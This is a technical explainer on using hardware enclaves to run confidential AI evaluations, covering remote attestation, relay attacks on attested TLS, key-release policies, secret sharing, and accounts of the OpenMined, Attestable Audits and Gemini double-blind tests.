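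The AI company Cohere offers its models in enclaves under the name Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a program on the customer's side checks AMD-based deployments. The program sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has signed. The program checks NVIDIA's signature on the verdict before applying its own policy. NVIDIA also offers a verifier that customers can run themselves, so that a fault in the online service can't cause a bad report to be accepted. Customers who run it still rely on NVIDIA for the reference values and certificates.

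Two valid reports do not prove that the CPU and the GPU are in the same machine. Suppose the host has one server with the approved CPU enclave and a GPU in ordinary mode, and a second server with a GPU in confidential mode. The host could forward the verifier's nonce to both servers, then return the CPU report from the first and the GPU report from the second. Both reports would be genuine and fresh, but the weights would end up in the first server's GPU memory, which the host can read.

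The CPU enclave can rule this out because it checks the GPU's identity when the two set up their encrypted session. To link that check to the evidence, the enclave requests the GPU's report with a nonce derived from the verifier's, and puts a hash of that report in the report data field of its own. The remote verifier then checks both reports and recomputes the hash.

A machine with eight GPUs needs eight GPU reports, and the policy should state the number. The remote verifier doesn't see the session, so it relies on the approved program to check that the GPU report and the session belong to the same device, and to send the weights only over that session. Reviewers of the source code should confirm that the program does both. Cohere's documentation mentions a combined attestation of CPU and GPU but doesn't explain how it rules out combining reports from two different machines, so customers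 should ask.

### Tying the report to the connection

The report must also come from the machine that will receive the secrets. Suppose the verifier makes every check so far but ignores this one. The host can then cheat as follows:

1. The evaluator connects to what it believes is the enclave and sends a nonce.
2. An ordinary computer belonging to the host answers, and forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave running the approved software.
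3. The enclave returns a report that is correct in every field.
4. The ordinary computer passes on the report, together with a public key of its own.
5. The evaluator encrypts the key to the questions with that public key, and the host decrypts it.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack, in which a malicious program gets another machine with the expected software to produce the evidence in its place. The nonce doesn't prevent this because the report is fresh. Reddy (2026), who is working on an IETF draft about the problem, attributes it to systems that validate the evidence and the key separately.

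This is why the enclave's own public key has to be in the report. Because the report data has only 64 bytes, the enclave stores a hash of everything it needs to fix:

$$d = H(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, g)$$

Here $n$ is the nonce, $pk$ the enclave's public key and $g$ the hash of the GPU report. The verifier recomputes $d$ with the public key it received. If the host has substituted its own key, the result does not match the attested value. Cohere's service works this way, and the machines that route customers' requests to the enclaves see only ciphertext.

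Another design ties the report to a single connection. When a browser opens a secure connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the server sends a fresh public value $Y = g^y$, where $g$ is now a fixed public number and $y$ a secret one. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of $Y$ into the report. The client sees $Y$ in its own connection and recomputes the hash, so a report made for any other connection fails this check. The system attests only a $Y$ that belongs to an active connection on the enclave. Without that rule, an attacker could get a genuine enclave to attest a value from the attacker's computer.

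### The flaw reported in July 2026

In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised an article in The Register, which reported that researchers had tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection and that none had prevented relay attacks. The summary treats as one two pieces of research on different attacks, both led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden.

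Both concern attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. The two sides then encrypt application data, such as the decryption key for a set of model weights, with a separate key. In many products the enclave sends its attestation report during the handshake.

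Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on an IETF draft. Both protocols replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who has stolen the attestation key of any machine, anywhere, can then redirect the connection to that machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse their own machines so that clients can reject all others. This is similar to the list of approved chips that a neutral host could keep.

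Newer research examines relay attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven choices for the report data with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They tested two kinds of nonce, a value derived from the client's opening message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. All seven failed. If the report data contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) explicitly assumes the attacker has. With that key, the attacker can complete the handshake in the enclave's name while the real enclave supplies the report. These attacks are possible because the enclave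 sends the report before the key for application data exists, so the report cannot include anything derived from that key.

Several developers have confirmed the problem. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel chips. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July. Another vendor, Privasys, abandoned the method in September, when the IETF draft had already been withdrawn. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still counted Edgeless's Contrast and Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp as vulnerable. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack. According to Sardar, one of the reviewers said they had not used formal methods, the kind of mathematical analysis ProVerif performs.

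The main public objection is to the headlines. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but argues that it does not break the hardware or remote attestation itself. He is head of engineering at Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the research supports him on this point. Its attacks assume sound hardware and target only the way certain protocols use the report.

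On a more technical point, researchers disagree about how much the attack requires. *TEE Anchor* treats a design that binds the server's certificate into the report data as robust because, under its assumptions, leaking the private key would take a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues list other ways the key could leak. An operator might install it from outside, a bug might expose it, or the enclave might generate a predictable one. For the last case, they cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signalling success. How serious the attack is therefore depends largely on how well a given enclave guards its private key.

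The official severity score is 7.5 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records that an attack needs local access and is highly complex. Sardar and colleagues note that the hardware attacks have lower scores, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because TEE.fail, which extracts the signing keys, has no score.

Sardar and colleagues recommend that the enclave attest after the handshake. Both sides then derive a value from the finished connection's secret keys, and the enclave puts it into the report data. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, with different keys, so a relayed report contains the wrong value. A successor to the withdrawn draft, from some of the same authors, keeps the report in the handshake and adds a second one afterwards. Sardar and colleagues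 accept that the later report may prevent relays, but see no reason to keep the earlier one.

Van Lare proposes attesting enclaves first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to set up the connection. But the secret presumably reaches the enclave encrypted with a key that the report identifies, so an attacker who has the private half of that key can decrypt the secret too.

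The same applies to the brokers in the 1,000-question test, which encrypt their messages with the public key in the report. They depend on the enclave's private key staying inside it, though not on the TLS handshake. The enclave can limit the damage from a leaked key by generating a new key pair for each exchange and deleting it afterwards. If the parties use attested TLS instead, they should require a report made after the handshake.

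### Who does the checking

RFC 9334 describes two ways to have an enclave's report checked. In the passport pattern, the enclave sends its report to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check pattern, the enclave gives its raw report to the relying party, which has a verifier check it.

Cohere uses both. On Intel machines, the enclave answers a challenge from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and receives a signed token valid for a few minutes. The customer's program checks Intel's signature on it. On AMD machines, the program sends its own nonce, receives the raw report and checks the CPU part itself. Absmach's *TLS and TEEs* describes a background check in Cocos AI too, where the user's command-line tool compares the evidence with a local policy file.

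With a passport, the nonce comes from the verification service, so the customer knows only that the evidence is at most a few minutes old. The customer also has to check which policy the service applied, using the policy name and hash in Intel's token. Without this check, a host might register a policy that accepts any software and present a valid token.

The passport model suits a public service with thousands of customers, but an evaluation has only two relying parties and a few exchanges, so the background-check model fits it better. Both sides keep the raw report so that readers can repeat the check.

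| Verifier | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each party itself | No outside service decides | Each party must maintain software, reference values and revocation lists |
| The cloud company's service | Little work | The host checks its own machine |
| The chip manufacturer's service | Adds no new company to trust | A fault at the manufacturer affects both the keys and the verdict |
| A neutral third party | Readers who distrust both sides may accept its result | Somebody has to pay it, and both sides have to trust its competence |

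Many companies hesitate to adopt confidential computing because verifying attestation themselves takes a lot of work. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* explains that some forms of attestation need reference values for every combination of firmware, bootloader, kernel and settings in a fleet of machines, and cites a survey in which 84% of IT leaders named validation as their top obstacle to adoption. An evaluation is easier because the parties agree on one image and one type of machine. They can also use existing verification software, as Cohere's customers do, but Cohere wrote that software, so someone independent has to read its code.

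The cloud company's service is the weakest choice when the host is also the model owner, as Google was in the 2026 pilot. A chip manufacturer's service is better, because the parties already trust the manufacturer's keys. Intel also offers customers cryptographic proof that the components of its service ran unmodified inside SGX enclaves. This proof protects them against a rogue employee at the service, but it depends on Intel's own hardware and keys, so it won't persuade anyone who distrusts Intel.

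For the 1,000-question test, the evaluator and the model owner should probably each run their own open-source verifier. A neutral party can run one too if outside readers would believe neither of them.

### A policy that accepts one report and rejects another

Suppose a neutral host has 12 TDX machines, each with one NVIDIA H100. The evaluator's policy might look like this. The values are invented and the hashes are shortened.

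| Check | Policy | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Sent no more than 60 seconds ago | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Certificate chain | Ends at Intel's root key | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation | Today's list, with no certificate from the chain on it | Passed | Passed |
| Chip | One of the host's 12 | Machine 4 | Machine 9 |
| TDX firmware | Version 7 or later | 7 | 8 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Off |
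| Firmware measurement | 5be2… | 5be2… | 5be2… |
| Kernel and test program | c417… | c417… | c417… |
| GPU report | NVIDIA's chain, confidential mode on, debug off | Passed | Passed |
| Report data | Hash of the nonce, the offered public key and the GPU report | Expected a91c…, found a91c… | Expected 3fd2…, found a07e… |
| Decision | Accept only if every check passes | Accept | Reject |

Report B comes from a genuine machine with the approved software and newer firmware than machine 4, but the public key offered to the evaluator is not the one in the report. The cause may be innocent. For example, the enclave may have restarted and made a new key while the host was still handing out the old one. The evaluator can send a new nonce and try again. If the evaluator had left the report data out of its policy, it would have accepted report B and sent the decryption key for the 1,000 questions to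 whoever holds the private key that matches the offered public key.

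## Releasing the keys to the weights and the test questions

The evaluator has accepted report A from the enclave on machine 4 of the neutral host, and can now have its key broker send that enclave the key that decrypts the 1,000 questions.

### Two keys for each file

The model owner protects its 1.488 TB of weights with envelope encryption. It encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte key, called the data key, and then encrypts the data key with another key, called the wrapping key. It stores the encrypted data key next to the weights, and the wrapping key stays with the broker.

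DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, says that attestation "gates the key, not the model". The encrypted weights can sit on the host's disk, and the broker handles only a 32-byte key, however large the model is. The owner can replace the wrapping key without encrypting the weights again.

The encryption should also detect changes, as AES-GCM does. Otherwise the host could flip bits in the encrypted file and damage weights it cannot read. The model commitment is a second safeguard, because the program recomputes the root after decryption.

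Key services differ in which of the two keys they release. Amazon's service keeps the wrapping key and returns the data key. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes a service that stores a key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for keeping keys, and can release that key to an attested enclave. An enclave that receives a wrapping key can open every file whose data key is protected by it, so an owner using this service should create a new wrapping key for each evaluation.

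### One release, from request to shutdown

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence for a company whose model runs on somebody else's machine. For the evaluator's questions it would go like this:

1. The test program asks the evaluator's broker for the data key to the question file. The broker replies with a challenge, which is a fresh nonce.
2. The enclave makes a new key pair and returns an attestation report, which passes the same checks as report A.
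3. The broker reads the verifier's result and applies its release policy, which states which enclaves may have this particular key. In NVIDIA's version it also confirms the identity of whoever is asking.
4. The broker decrypts the data key with the wrapping key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it. In its log it notes the time, the chip, the measurement and the name of the data key.
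5. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, then decrypts the questions in protected memory.
6. After signing the score, the program overwrites the data key and the questions. The enclave shuts down, the chip discards the memory key, and the host is left with ciphertext.

The evaluator cannot watch step 6, so it relies on having read the code that overwrites the secrets. The host could also leave the enclave running for weeks, so the program should erase each secret right after its last use instead of waiting for the shutdown.

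Step 3 fails if the broker cannot identify which program on the machine is requesting a key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's version of Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers on many machines. The company's enclave covers a whole machine, and the hardware measures it before any containers start. Two containers on the same machine therefore have the same attestation, and either could have fetched the other's key. Confidential AI now also requires each workload to prove which code it is running. A container with a different image, or with the right image but different start-up options, can get the encrypted weights but not the key. In the 1,000-question test, the same gap would let any other container on machine 4 request the questions.

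### Two brokers with separate policies

The model owner also runs a broker. The two brokers don't need to trust each other or communicate, because each sends its key directly to the enclave. Their policies might look like this, using the same invented values as before.

| Condition | Model owner's broker | Evaluator's broker |
|---|---|---|
| Key it guards | Data key for the weights | Data key for the questions |
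| Test program | c417… | c417… |
| What its reviewers looked for in that program | Nothing leaves except the signed result | No question leaves |
| TDX firmware | Version 8 or later | Version 7 or later |
| Model | Any | Root matches the published commitment |
| Releases | One per evaluation | One per evaluation |

Machine 4 has firmware version 7. The evaluator's broker accepts it, but the model owner's broker rejects it, so the test cannot run there. Machine 9 has version 8, so both brokers will accept it if its enclave presents the right public key.

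The weights should be released before the test questions. The test program should fetch the weights, compute their root, and send the root to the evaluator's broker in a second attestation report. The broker can then confirm that the committed model is loaded before it releases the questions. If the evaluator refuses to release them, the program should erase the weights from memory after a set time.

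Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kubernetes containers inside enclaves, has a feature called init-data that helps tie the two policies together. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the host supplies this text at start-up, the hardware records its hash, and a broker can make any part of it a condition for releasing a key. The parties could include the model's root, the hash of the question file and a run number. If the host changed any of these, both brokers would detect the change. The feature needs a suitable hardware field, which SEV-SNP and TDX have.

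The workload provider and the data owner have opposing interests in an evaluation, so each should run its own copy of Trustee, the project's broker software, which normally runs on behalf of one or the other. If they shared a broker, its administrator could rewrite the rules for releasing both keys, even if each key had its own rule. *Policies* gives an example of such separate rules, in which one releases a secret only to AMD enclaves and another releases a different secret only to Intel enclaves. The standard set-up gives a workload the address of only one broker, so the test program would probably need extra code to reach the second.

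A dishonest host could also direct the enclave to a fake broker. That broker would receive no secrets, since keys are sent only to the enclave. It could supply a key for a different file that the host had put on the disk, but that file's hash would not match the commitment.

### Splitting one key between several parties

Each broker so far holds the whole key to its own file, but some files call for joint control. For example, a full transcript of the test contains the evaluator's questions next to the model's answers, and the two parties may want to be able to open it only together, if there is a dispute. The enclave can generate a key $K$ for the transcript, split it into shares, encrypt one share to each party and erase $K$.

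The simplest split uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The enclave picks a random string $K_1$ as long as the key and computes $K_2 = K \oplus K_1$. Anyone with both shares gets the key back, because

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

With 8 bits, if $K$ is 10110010 and $K_1$ is 01101100, then $K_2$ is 11011110. Somebody who has only $K_2$ learns nothing about $K$, because each of the 256 possible keys matches it with exactly one $K_1$. Cutting the key in half would be much weaker, because each party would know half of the bits.

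In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of three shares are enough. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a straight line:

$$f(x) = K + ax \bmod p$$

Here $p$ is a public prime number larger than any possible key, $a$ is a random secret number, and "mod $p$" means that the arithmetic wraps around at $p$, as a clock does at 12. The shares are $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. With $p = 101$, $K = 42$ and $a = 17$, they are 59, 76 and 93. The holders of 59 and 93 can together work out that the line rises by 34 over two steps, or 17 per step, so the key is 59 − 17 = 42. The holder of 59 alone cannot narrow down the key, because a line through that point can lead to any key between 0 and 100.

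| Arrangement | What it prevents | If one holder refuses | If one holder loses its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broker has $K$ | Anyone opening the file without that broker | The file stays closed | The file is unreadable unless there is a backup |
| $K_1 \oplus K_2$ | Either holder, or a thief who robs one of them, opening the file alone | The file stays closed | The file is unreadable for good |
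| 2 of 3 | Any single holder opening the file alone | The other two can open it | The other two can open it and make new shares |

If the third shareholder is an auditor, the evaluator and the auditor can open the file against the model owner's wishes. That may be right for a transcript in a dispute, but few owners would accept it for their weights. The owner can keep a veto by holding $K_1$ and giving copies of $K_2$ to both the evaluator and the auditor. If one of them loses its copy, the other's can still be used, but the owner's share still needs a backup.

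Splitting the weights key puts no limit on the owner, who has the weights anyway. It protects against a break-in at one broker.

Two holders could combine their shares on a laptop, without using an enclave. To restrict $K$ to approved software, each holder has to keep its share in a broker that checks for an acceptable attestation report before releasing the share, and the enclave has to combine the shares. A holder might also send a false share, in which case the file fails to decrypt and nobody knows who was at fault. Publishing a hash of every share beforehand makes it possible to identify the false one.

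### Services that release keys

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers attach attestation conditions to a key. These work with Nitro Enclaves and with NitroTPM, which provides similar attestation for ordinary AWS virtual machines. A customer can write the hash of one enclave image into the key's policy, and AWS then denies decryption requests that lack a valid attestation document from an enclave.

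The attestation condition restricts only the permission it is attached to. If another line of the same policy lets a server decrypt without attestation, the enclave adds no protection. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for bad settings, rates this error as high severity because an intruder on the machine that hosts the enclave could use the key. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, a guide for software that encrypts Shamir shares with AWS keys, adds an explicit denial of every decryption without attestation. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere.

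On Azure, customers write the release policy when they create the key. The key vault accepts only tokens from Microsoft's own verification service and compares their claims with the policy. Microsoft therefore runs the machine, checks the report and keeps the key.

Trustee, the broker from Confidential Containers, can run anywhere. It decides whether to release a key in two stages. First, it uses an attestation policy to compare the report with the reference values and produce a token that rates the enclave, with "affirming" as the best rating. A valid signature alone is not enough at this stage, as Kvant Cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) notes. Trustee then applies a resource policy to the token and the name of the requested key.

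Trustee's default resource policy, however, releases any key to any genuine enclave, whatever software is inside. NVIDIA accurately describes the default as refusing clients without valid enclave evidence, but that description makes it sound safer than it is. A host could run its own program in a genuine enclave and get the key to the weights. To prevent this, the parties have to supply reference values and replace the default with a rule that requires an "affirming" rating. Red Hat sells a version with a "Permissive" profile that allows all requests. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* recommends this profile for development and testing.

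Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* advises running the broker in a trusted place, such as one's own server, a third party's server, or another enclave. The broker stores keys as files on the server's disk unless the administrator connects it to an HSM or another key store. Anyone who has the administrator's private key can change the policies, so this key needs as much protection as the weights.

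The Weight Custody Manifest comes from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as an open standard for developers who send encrypted weights to a customer's machines. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. The exchange resembles the six steps above, with a single-use challenge and a key sealed to one launch of the workload. An evaluator that runs a secret model on its own servers is in the customer's position, but it would still need a broker for the test questions because the standard protects only the weights.

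OPAQUE published 91 conformance checks at four levels. They test whether software follows the logic of the protocol, using made-up attestation evidence and root certificates, and they skip cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing all 91 therefore shows that the software follows the protocol's logic, but not whether it would correctly accept or reject a given server with its own firmware and GPUs. The checks also can't detect an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key, because signatures forged with that key are valid. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

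OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence than the 91 checks, but it comes from the developer, and the standard is still a preview.

| Service | Who checks the report | Who sets the release policy | Main drawback for an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon | The customer who owns the key | Amazon is also the host |
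| Azure | Microsoft | The customer, when creating the key | Microsoft is also the host |
| Trustee | Whoever runs it | The holder of the administrator's key | The default policy accepts any real enclave |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The key broker | The model's developer | A preview whose public tests use no real hardware |

For the 1,000-question test, two copies of Trustee on the parties' own servers look like the best fit, provided both sides write strict policies. A cloud key service takes less work and may be good enough for a small model and questions of modest value.

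### How a release goes wrong

The most serious failure occurs when the host also controls the key service, because it can then take the key without any attestation report and decrypt the questions on an ordinary computer. The evidence doesn't reveal this, since the official run still produces a correct report and a genuine score. The service's log may list an extra release, but the same company writes the log and could omit it. An evaluator can spot the risk beforehand if the contract names one company as host, verifier and keeper of the keys. If it has to use such a service, it can split the key and keep one share on its own server. Polygon, a blockchain company that keeps users' keys in enclaves, says that independent organisations operate its key policies for a similar reason.

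Loose policies are more common and easier to find. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes one that checks who signed an SGX enclave. On its own, that condition accepts every program the signer ever released, including old versions with known leaks. A measurement of all zeros is another bad sign. Nitro enclaves in debug mode report that value, so a policy that accepts it gives the key to any debug enclave. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* uses the value for a first trial and warns readers never to give debug enclaves production secrets. If somebody forgets to remove the trial line, everyone with access to the account's enclaves can get the key.

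Policies tend to loosen because every software update changes the measurements, and someone then has to update the policy. An IETF draft calls this upkeep a possible obstacle to adoption. To reduce the work, whoever maintains the policy may leave old measurements in place when adding new ones, or accept anything from a trusted signer. The evaluator can check for a loose policy before the real run by requesting a dummy key from enclaves that should be refused, such as one running last month's image or a debug build. If any of them gets the key, the policy is too loose.

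An attacker might also replay an approval. If the broker accepts the same token twice, it sends the key twice, although a key encrypted to the original enclave's public key is useless to anyone else. The larger danger in an evaluation is that the host can obtain fresh approvals. It can restart the approved enclave 50 times, pass a genuine attestation check each time, run the test 50 times and show the evaluator only the best score. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because each approval is new. The broker has to record the run number and refuse a second release for that run. Two releases for one run are a warning sign. If the machine crashes partway through, both parties should have to approve the repeat.

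Keys also leak when software saves them by accident. A test program with detailed logging might print the data key, or a crash might write the enclave's memory to disk. One of Trustee's set-up examples has the administrator type the secret as part of a command, and many systems save typed commands in a history file. Backups of the broker's disk may contain the key files. To find such leaks, the parties can rehearse with a dummy key and then search every log, crash file and backup for it, in each of the usual text encodings.

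If the evaluator loses its wrapping key and the encrypted file is its only copy of the questions, nobody can ever repeat the test or look for errors in the 1,000 answers. The signed score and the hashes survive, but the questions can't be recovered from them. If the evaluator has another copy, it can use the published hash to prove that the copy is the right one. A 2-of-3 backup guards against losing the key, and an occasional trial recovery shows whether the shares still work.

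The broker cannot prevent some failures. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that confidential containers do not protect against flaws in the approved program, or against a host that refuses to run the program or stops it partway.

### What revocation can undo

Suppose the model owner's broker releases the weights key at 10:00. At 10:20 a researcher reports a flaw in the test program, and at 10:21 the owner removes the program's measurement from its policy. The broker then refuses every request from that program, but the enclave that started at 10:00 already has the key and the decrypted weights, and keeps running. Help Net Security reports that developers who use the Weight Custody Manifest can withdraw access later, but this too only prevents further key releases.

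The test program can narrow the gap by requesting permission from the broker every ten minutes and erasing everything if the broker refuses or doesn't reply. This requires a clock that the host cannot slow down. It also requires the program to keep running as written, and an attacker who exploits the flaw may switch off the check or copy the weights first.

Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help against somebody who has the data key, because the data key still opens any old copy of the encrypted file. Encrypting the weights again with a new data key protects only the new copies.

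Destroying a key works better than revoking it when the secret has never left the enclave. Once nobody has the data key or any means of recovering it, every encrypted copy of the file is unreadable, including copies the host made secretly. If there are no backups, destroying either share of an XOR split is enough, while a 2-of-3 split requires destroying two shares. Nobody can prove to an outsider that they kept no copy, so the outsider has to trust a promise, or the approved code if the key never existed outside an enclave.

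Neither method helps once a secret has leaked. The evaluator can retire the 1,000 questions and write new ones, but the owner of a stolen model has no similar remedy. This justifies the owner's stricter firmware rule, even though it prevented the parties from using machine 4.

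## Running the evaluation and controlling what leaves the enclave

Both brokers have sent their keys to the enclave on machine 9, so the test program can now decrypt the weights and ask the model the 1,000 questions. The remaining decision is which results may leave the enclave. A score alone reveals almost nothing about the model but does little to explain the result, while a full record of the model's computation could expose its design and perhaps its weights.

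Few organisations have run such a test, and most of them used material that was already public.

### The 2024 rehearsal

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

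The evaluation used a public model and public data, so neither side put a secret at risk. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's private data. The enclave ran on a Microsoft Azure machine with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and one H100 GPU.

The parties used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for running code on data that the code's author is not allowed to see. Each party set up a PySyft server with its real file and a mock version containing made-up data in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mocks, then submitted it with policies stating what the code could read, what it could output and when it could run. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code. PySyft sent the real files to the enclave over encrypted connections, ran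 the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut the enclave down.

With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), a second account, says the evaluation took under two hours.

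A real evaluation would probably take longer than 28 minutes. Both files were public, so reviewers had little reason to be suspicious and no lawyer had to worry about a leak. Participants still found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign of security like the padlock in a web browser. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2, but most commercial owners would object.

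### Attestable Audits on Amazon's enclaves

The 2024 trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Schnabl, Beresford and colleagues were more interested in giving outsiders a result they could check. Their three-step protocol of 2025 shrinks the model in an attested step, then audits it, then serves it to the public from an enclave.

After the model owner and the auditor check the attestation report and upload their encrypted files, the enclave runs the audit code and the model in a sandbox. The sandbox prevents the code and the model from tampering with the software that hashes the files and signs the result. The audit code outputs a single aggregate result, which the enclave signs together with the hashes and publishes in a transparency log.

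The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. They tested a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic chat. For comparison, they ran the same copy on ordinary CPUs and the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | No enclave, GPU |
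|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself made the model only 10% slower. Nearly all of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. If the answers to the 1,000 questions came to 200,000 tokens, this enclave would take about 30 hours to generate them and the GPU about 17 minutes. The price doubled because a Nitro enclave needs a larger machine, with enough cores and memory to set some aside for it.

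According to the paper's summary, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. But the second figure compares an ordinary CPU with a GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl, Beresford and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

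Releasing only one number can also mislead, as the MMLU result shows. The scoring program could not read some of the answers, and excluding them raises the enclave's accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%. About one answer in ten was therefore in the wrong format. Someone who received only the 51.4% would think it measured how well the model knows the subject. An audit program should at least output the number of unreadable answers too, which reveals almost nothing about the model or the questions.

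### The Gemini tests

The first tests with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced them on 27 August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

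According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Trask and colleagues lay out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. The two agree to work together.
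2. One of them starts a GPU enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each party uses PySyft to ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts. They can skip this when a standard interface is enough.
5. Each party uploads its secret files and its code, with parts redacted if it wishes.
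6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with the enclave's confirmation that the redacted parts call only functions on an allow-list, and then approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose, or to both.

In this order, the weights and the prompts are both in the enclave before anyone has approved the code that will use them. The evaluator therefore depends on PySyft to block unapproved code. As a precaution, a key broker can withhold the key to the prompts until the review is over.

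The test ran on one Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and a single H100. Google's model server exchanged data with the rest of the software through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same computer without using the network.

The choice of machine may have revealed an upper limit on the model's size to the evaluators. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so if all the weights were on the GPU at one byte per parameter, the model has fewer than 80 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive.

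AVERI's staff graded the answers, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the run. Human grading suits a safety test, where a person often has to judge whether an answer is harmful. But the attestation covers at most how the answers were produced, so readers of the final score have to take AVERI's grading on trust, unless AVERI publishes the graded answers and gives up keeping those prompts secret.

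Trask and colleagues publish neither a score nor a running time, and their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. The tests are therefore better evidence that two organisations can agree to do this than that the method is fast or adds little overhead. The paper identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which is plausible, but the only timing evidence for this is the call in 2024.

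Related systems exist outside language models. MLCommons also develops MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on patient data that stays in the hospital. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf now runs on Google's confidential computing service, which hides the patients' data from the model's developer and the model's code from the hospital. ManaTEE, an open-source project that began at TikTok, lets analysts write code against made-up data and then runs that code on the real data in an enclave.

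### When one company has three roles

Trask and colleagues admit three shortfalls in the Gemini tests: the allow-list check covered only part of Google's inference code, outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

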